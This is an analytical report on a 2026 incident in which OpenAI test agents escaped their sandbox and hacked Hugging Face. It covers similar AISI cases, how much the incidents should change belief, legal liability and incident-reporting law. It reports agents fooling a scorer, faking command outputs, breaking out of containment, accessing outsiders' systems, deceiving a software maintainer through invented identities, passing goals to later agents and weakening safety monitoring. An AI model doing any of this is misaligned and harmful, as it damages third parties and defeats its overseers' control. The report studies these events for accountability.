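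This reply is persuasive for a single run but incomplete as an account of takeover, because takeover needs a lasting aim and a wish to pass one test should end with the test. The message board partly provided such an aim. Agents passed their projects on to successors before they stopped, and Cotra notes that the agents of 19 July found the old board and built on the work there. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident. A project could therefore continue after every agent that worked on it had stopped, even though no agent had a lasting goal. This goes further than the example of the boat going round in circles, but the projects were still about cheating on ExploitGym.

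Cotra agrees with the critics that the agents' indifference to people was the most reassuring feature of the incident, but disagrees with them about how much to rely on it. The agents seldom thought about human reviewers, and on 19 July they were so conspicuous that they set off the alarm. Cotra thinks they were indifferent because they happened to have read that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts, so they tried to fool a scorer. If they had read that people check for cheating, as people at METR do, they might have tried as hard to fool people. The same models write letters and give relationship advice, so they understand well how people think. Cotra also argues that watching staff messages and keeping traffic low would have been no harder for the agents than what they did.

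That is plausible but untested. Besides imagining what a reviewer might think, the agents would have had to keep hundreds of others quiet on a board where anyone could post, and even their rules for much simpler things often failed. The critics can't treat the indifference as a fixed property of AI agents, because agents in another test the same month did try to deceive people.

### Similar cases

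AISI discovered that case on 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was still tracking down copies of its research model. The institute had carried out 122 test runs with seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

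In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

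Each incident provides evidence that the other lacks. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox but seldom tried to deceive people, while AISI's agents did deceive people. AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't need to break out, and none of them tried to escape the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

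However, AISI's case is weaker evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, because the institute hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people and can't yet tell how far they believed the scenario was fictional. Its phrase "potentially deceptive behaviours" is more cautious than the "heap of deception" in the headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI also stopped these agents much faster, ending all the runs within an hour of its alert, although the behaviour had begun three days before.

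METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had collected smaller incidents before July. According to Cotra, the most ambitious of them involved one agent and lasted a few hours. In one incident, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried several ways of hacking into METR to get the service running again. In October, OpenAI also reported cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is closer to the threat models than anything done to raise a test score.

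The number of reports can't show that such behaviour is becoming more common, because companies began searching their old records after July. OpenAI found several of the 19 incidents on its public list months after they happened. AISI is also auditing its past tests and may add older cases. A fair comparison would use the same search method on equal numbers of runs by older and newer models, on the same tasks.

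Better reporting doesn't explain everything, however. Models from two companies, tested by different organisations, have targeted outsiders' systems to finish a task and left messages for other agents. This behaviour is a pattern, even if its frequency is unknown. METR was already looking for serious cases before July and found nothing on this scale, which suggests that the worst cases really have become worse. But most of these tests combined hard problems, strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, so they are poor evidence about an agent that books travel or answers customers' questions.

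### How far one event should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change of mind. It multiplies the odds a person gave a hypothesis $H$ beforehand by how much better that hypothesis predicted the event:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{event}\mid H)}{P(\text{event}\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Let $H$ be the claim that current training methods often produce agents that will break through safeguards when they get stuck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident like July's had a 60% chance of happening by now if $H$ is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The incident then multiplies the odds of $H$ by 6. Someone who thought $H$ was 25% likely would go from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who was already 90% sure would go to about 98%.

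This explains why well-informed people reacted so differently. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the incident was less surprising than people's surprise at it, given earlier cases and the warning signs within OpenAI. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI staff were "unsurprised". The incident confirmed the views of people who had expected something like it, but it should have shifted sceptics' views a lot.

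The incident is some evidence against the claim that agents have a lasting aim of escaping human control. Agents with that aim would have had good reason to avoid attention, but the agents in July acted conspicuously. If such an incident is half as likely when agents have that aim, someone who gave the claim a 5% probability should lower it to about 2.6%. That drop is probably too large, because people mostly learn about the incidents that agents fail to hide. Cotra calls the July incident perhaps the clearest warning anyone will get, because more careful agents might do more damage and leave much less to investigate.

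The 700 attackers also count for less than 700 separate observations. Where every pair of agents is equally alike, statisticians estimate the number of independent observations as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ measures how similar their choices are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 700 agents and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the result is about 10. Cybernetic Forests' point about one model run many times is therefore correct as a point about evidence. As a point about danger it works the other way, as Patel argues, because near-identical agents are unlikely to check or report one another.

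The July incident is also consistent with several explanations of the agents' behaviour. One is that the models have learned to pursue whatever they think a grader rewards. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues for this explanation over the view that the agents followed their instructions too zealously. It cites earlier experiments on OpenAI models that had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning but no safety training. These models became more likely to side with the grader even when the user or developer wanted something else. The article acknowledges that this doesn't prove reward-seeking caused the attack.

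| Explanation | What fits it | A test that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue whatever they think the grader rewards | Days of work on understanding and fooling the scorer | Run the same tasks with no score at all |
| Agents push on with an assigned task whatever the limits | Long runs on tasks that no model had solved | Give agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible |
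| Agents follow other agents | Hundreds joined after reading others' posts | Run them with no means of communicating |
| A hacking task brings out hacking | Every attacker had an ExploitGym task | Give them impossible tasks on other subjects |
| Agents seek access for its own sake | They collected credentials with no clear use for them | See whether they keep collecting after they have passed |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and they would need different remedies. An approved way for agents to give up on a task would help a lot if the problem is persistence, but very little if agents seek access for its own sake.

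The internal research model is the best subject for these tests because a different model might not behave the same way, but OpenAI has locked it away. Cotra considers that a mistake and wants OpenAI, and ideally outsiders, to experiment on the model under much tighter security. But the tests would need an environment that can contain the model, and in October OpenAI's strongest models were still finding ways out of the one it had rebuilt.

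## Who is responsible for the harm

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on who was legally responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and there was no public record of a criminal charge or a settlement. Two lawsuits over the attack were pending in San Francisco, one filed by the state of California and one by a nonprofit. Hugging Face hasn't sued. It reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was, but has since said it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The FBI declined to comment in July, and no federal criminal investigation has become public since. There is also no public record of a claim by Modal, its customer or the users whose tokens the agents took.

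### What officials and plaintiffs have done

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Two California Assembly committees | Joint hearing on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | Asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit from June |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | Sued OpenAI over the attack |
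| 30 September | California's attorney general | Served OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI over the attack |

Fifteen state attorneys general also sent OpenAI a joint letter telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that the testing is safe. They think OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had released. In September, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

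California's case is the most serious so far. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments badly and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

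The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. At $5,000 per violation for the two defendants together, they would owe $400,000 for 80 incidents, or about $88 million for the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who had heard the seller's false statements. On that basis, OpenAI could owe far more for misleading safety promises to millions of users than for the attack.

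The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The known harm fell on Hugging Face and a few account holders, so the state has to show a threat to the public at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites the danger to critical infrastructure and institutions. Incidents that came to light after the attack, in which agents probed government websites, may help the state more on this point than the attack itself.

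Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or the state chose the words "lost control", and the two sides may disagree about which incidents count.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. There is some evidence for this. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, mentions that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment had let Claude models onto the internet, where they got into other organisations' systems without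 permission. A shared problem is a reason for California to investigate other companies too, but it isn't much of a defence for restarting a test two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Its offences for damaging computers also require intent, either to gain access or to do damage, so carelessness alone is not enough. The agents clearly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but it is harder to identify a person who meant them to. No prosecutor or court has applied the statute to agents like these, so whether anyone broke it can only be inferred from its wording and from older cases.

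The researchers who launched the runs intended them to involve hacking, but only of assigned targets on OpenAI's own machines. There is no public evidence that any OpenAI employee knew of the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

The employees who approved the restart on 7 July are a closer case, because OpenAI knew by then what its agents had done to Artifactory. Approving the restart might have been reckless. US courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case, the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and patched the flaw it knew about, which looks more like an inadequate repair than an effort to avoid knowing.

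A US company can be guilty of a crime if an employee commits it at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee must have the necessary intent, and software isn't an employee. One agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. If a human hacker had written this, it would be close to a confession. But the agent can't be put on trial under US law, and there is no settled way to treat its reasoning as the company's state of mind.

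The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI programs are risky agents without intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behaviour. A legislature could apply this argument by making it a crime to run hacking agents recklessly. Under the wording of current federal law, a charge against OpenAI or its staff seems unlikely. Hugging Face's belief that OpenAI meant no harm makes a case less attractive to prosecutors, though it doesn't bind them.

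### The nonprofit's attempt to use hacking law

LASST is trying to avoid the problem of intent by relying on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. The owner of a hacked computer can sue under this law directly. LASST isn't the owner, so it argues that breaking this law was also an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the nonprofit went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

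LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps plaintiffs, but they must still prove the knowledge that the hacking law requires, and a company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that others were at fault. The law also applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is staff time rather than a hacked server.

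LASST therefore has to prove that people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The best evidence for this is that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, but this doesn't show that anyone knew the agents would break into someone's servers.

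LASST may have less trouble showing it has the right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count, and LASST's total appears to be smaller than the association's.

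Even if LASST wins, little might change. It is not seeking damages, and part of the order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew in July what the agents were doing, OpenAI could have obeyed that order and the attack would still have happened. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, but a judge may find it too vague to enforce.

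### Negligence

To prove negligence, a plaintiff doesn't have to show intent, only that the defendant owed it a duty of care and caused damage by breaching that duty. Hugging Face is the natural plaintiff, though nobody has yet tested such a claim in court.

Duty is probably the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. California law generally holds people and companies responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. OpenAI chose to run the agents on its own machines with their usual restraints removed.

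For breach, US lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution was reasonable to expect if its cost $B$ was lower than the probability $P$ of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose that moving the tests off Artifactory would have cost OpenAI $500,000 in delay and engineering, and that an escape would cost outsiders $20 million (both figures are invented). OpenAI should then have moved the tests if the chance of an escape was above 2.5%. Courts rarely do this calculation with actual numbers. But agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken over Artifactory itself in June, so it's hard to see how anyone could have put the chance at 2.5% or less on 7 July.

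OpenAI's obvious defence is that the July flaw in Artifactory was a zero-day, which nobody could have patched because nobody knew about it, and that OpenAI had repaired the flaw it did know about within a day. This would be a good defence for most companies that use Artifactory, but it is much weaker for one that was using it to contain agents built to find and exploit flaws. To be liable, a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not its exact mechanism. Bonta's complaint calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). That is fair for an escape onto the internet, but it overstates how foreseeable a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on one company was.

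OpenAI could also argue that it followed common practice, since other researchers switch off safeguards for hacking tests. US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a whole industry careless. Sanjay Beri, the chief executive of the security company Netskope, told Bloomberg that threat researchers "don't put malware out there and let it do whatever it wants" (quoted by Claims Journal). Beri sells security products, but a jury could reasonably consider his comparison with how researchers handle malware.

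Whether the plaintiff can show that OpenAI's breach caused the harm depends on how the plaintiff describes the breach. If the complaint is only that OpenAI restarted too soon, OpenAI can reply that the same attack would have happened if it had waited a week and restarted with the same set-up. That reply doesn't work if the complaint is that OpenAI restarted with Artifactory still connected to the internet. Hugging Face's own mistakes wouldn't break the chain of causation, because it is foreseeable that an intruder will find a badly configured system.

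The main obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face could be the type of damage it suffered. It lost money investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure, but California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, without injury to a person or to property. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak hadn't damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to argue that the takeover damaged its machines, even if wiping them and reinstalling their software fixed the problem.

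The hacking statutes clearly cover the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion, but they require intent or knowledge. A victim could sue for negligence without proving either, but might not recover clean-up costs. A company whose agents break into someone's servers by accident might therefore not have to pay for the clean-up. Hugging Face has time to test this in court, since even the federal hacking law gives victims two years to sue.

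### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with explosives usually has to pay for any damage it causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this rule to activities that are unusual and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

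Running tens of thousands of hacking agents without safeguards is unusual. It is less clear whether reasonable care could make it safe. OpenAI's strongest models were still escaping from its rebuilt environment in October, which suggests that some danger remains. But the July escape followed several failures that ordinary care could have prevented, so it is a better example of negligence than of unavoidable danger.

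If OpenAI insists that nobody could have foreseen the flaws, it strengthens the case for strict liability by making its testing look more like an activity that care can't make safe. A plaintiff who proves that simple precautions would have worked weakens that case. Courts have also mostly applied strict liability to physical harm, so Hugging Face would again have to show more than financial loss. A court would probably prefer to decide the case on negligence.

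### Dividing the responsibility

| Party | Its part in the harm | Likely legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the agents, missed warnings and restarted the test with a known weak point | By far the highest |
| Hugging Face | Kept powerful keys within reach of machines that open strangers' files | Might recover less from OpenAI |
| Modal's customer | Let anyone on the internet run code in its container | Some, if anyone sues it |
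| JFrog | Sold software with flaws it didn't know about | Low |
| ExploitGym's authors | Published tasks that might be impossible | Very low |
| Users who exposed credentials | Left working tokens and passwords in public | Very low |

California juries divide fault by percentage, and plaintiffs cannot recover the share of damages that matches their own fault. In a hypothetical case, Hugging Face proves a loss of $10 million, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to OpenAI, 15% to Hugging Face and 5% to Modal's customer. Hugging Face could recover $8.5 million. If the losses were financial, it could collect the full amount from OpenAI, which would then have to pursue Modal's customer for $500,000. Plaintiffs therefore have little reason to sue anyone besides OpenAI.

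Hugging Face shouldn't bear much of the responsibility. Its permissions were too broad, but it never agreed to take part in a hacking test. It has more responsibility to its own users, because they trusted it with private data. The owners of the five datasets that the agents accessed might have a complaint against Hugging Face as well as OpenAI, though none has become public.

Modal's customer made a simple mistake. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that whoever set up the application on Modal had not done so securely. Adding a login would have cost almost nothing, so the barge formula also counts against this customer. But the agents already had internet access and might well have found another machine to work from.

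JFrog has the best claim to the defence that the flaws were zero-days, because it didn't know about them and fixed them within weeks of learning of them. JFrog also can't be sued under the federal hacking law for negligent software design. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and its published design included the transcript check that OpenAI left out. The people who left credentials exposed were careless, but they were also victims, because agents acted under their names.

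Moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent, unlike the shares of fault a jury assigns. OpenAI can be fully to blame for the restart while Hugging Face is also to blame for a configuration mistake that was years old. A decision can also be blameworthy without creating legal liability. Letting a suspicious run continue on 27 June probably wasn't a crime, and OpenAI may never have to pay damages for it, but it was one of the worst decisions in the incident. Most of the blame for it belongs to the company rather than to the staff on call, who had no rule requiring them to stop the run. Whether the agents themselves are to blame is a philosophical question that no court needs to settle, since any legal claim would ultimately be against a person or a company.

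No insurer has publicly said whether its policies would cover losses from the attack. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, the insurance trade press was already reporting growing interest in policies that exclude AI risks. A company in Hugging Face's position should check whether its cyber insurance covers an attack that no human ordered.

### Whether California law required a report

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a legal research institute, assess whether the July attack fits any of the law's four categories of incident. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage,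 and the attack caused no harm of that kind.

The fourth category requires no injury, but it has several conditions that must all hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
- It showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena found the first two conditions arguable and the third the hardest to meet, and concluded that the law arguably didn't apply. They wrote in July, before there was public evidence of whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, METR found that agents had faked the output of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, which makes the first condition easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that the faked outputs were small trials meant to fool a scorer, not its security staff. The exception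 for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack an assigned program, not whether it deceives its developer.

On the third condition, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The July attack involved both. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and the theft of benchmark files falls far short of either. A duty to report is therefore arguable but not clear.

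Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state agency Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked outputs. The hearing's background paper for lawmakers also left out the fourth category. It described the law as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack would obviously not qualify under that summary.

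If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, until about 4 August. Arnold and Llerena note that a report needs little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than the law requires. Their larger objection is that a company must work out whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it has to report. In this case, outside investigators needed several weeks and over a thousand transcripts to work that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead make reporting depend on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure. The July attack would qualify on all three grounds. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same problem.

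Another duty in SB 53 fits research models better. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the requirement that large developers send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the duty covers only assessments a company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward companies for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

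In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the state should have kept an earlier, broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September Newsom revived parts of that bill by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) also want California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

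### Whether EU law required a report

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and was not yet in force in July 2026. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models and had applied since August 2025. It requires their providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, although the Commission couldn't fine them for violations until August 2026.

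The internal research model was probably outside these rules. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one. The exemption may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was on sale when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and exposed private data.

That still has to amount to a serious incident, which under the Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last two seem possible here. Neither company has reported that the exposed data included personal information, but if it did, GPT-5.6 Sol's part might count as a breach of data protection law. No EU court has decided whether copying data or taking over a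 server is serious harm to property.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, is easier to apply. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. If the five days began when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, they ended on 25 July. OpenAI had told the public about the incident by then, but the code calls for a report to the AI Office, and the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI sent one.
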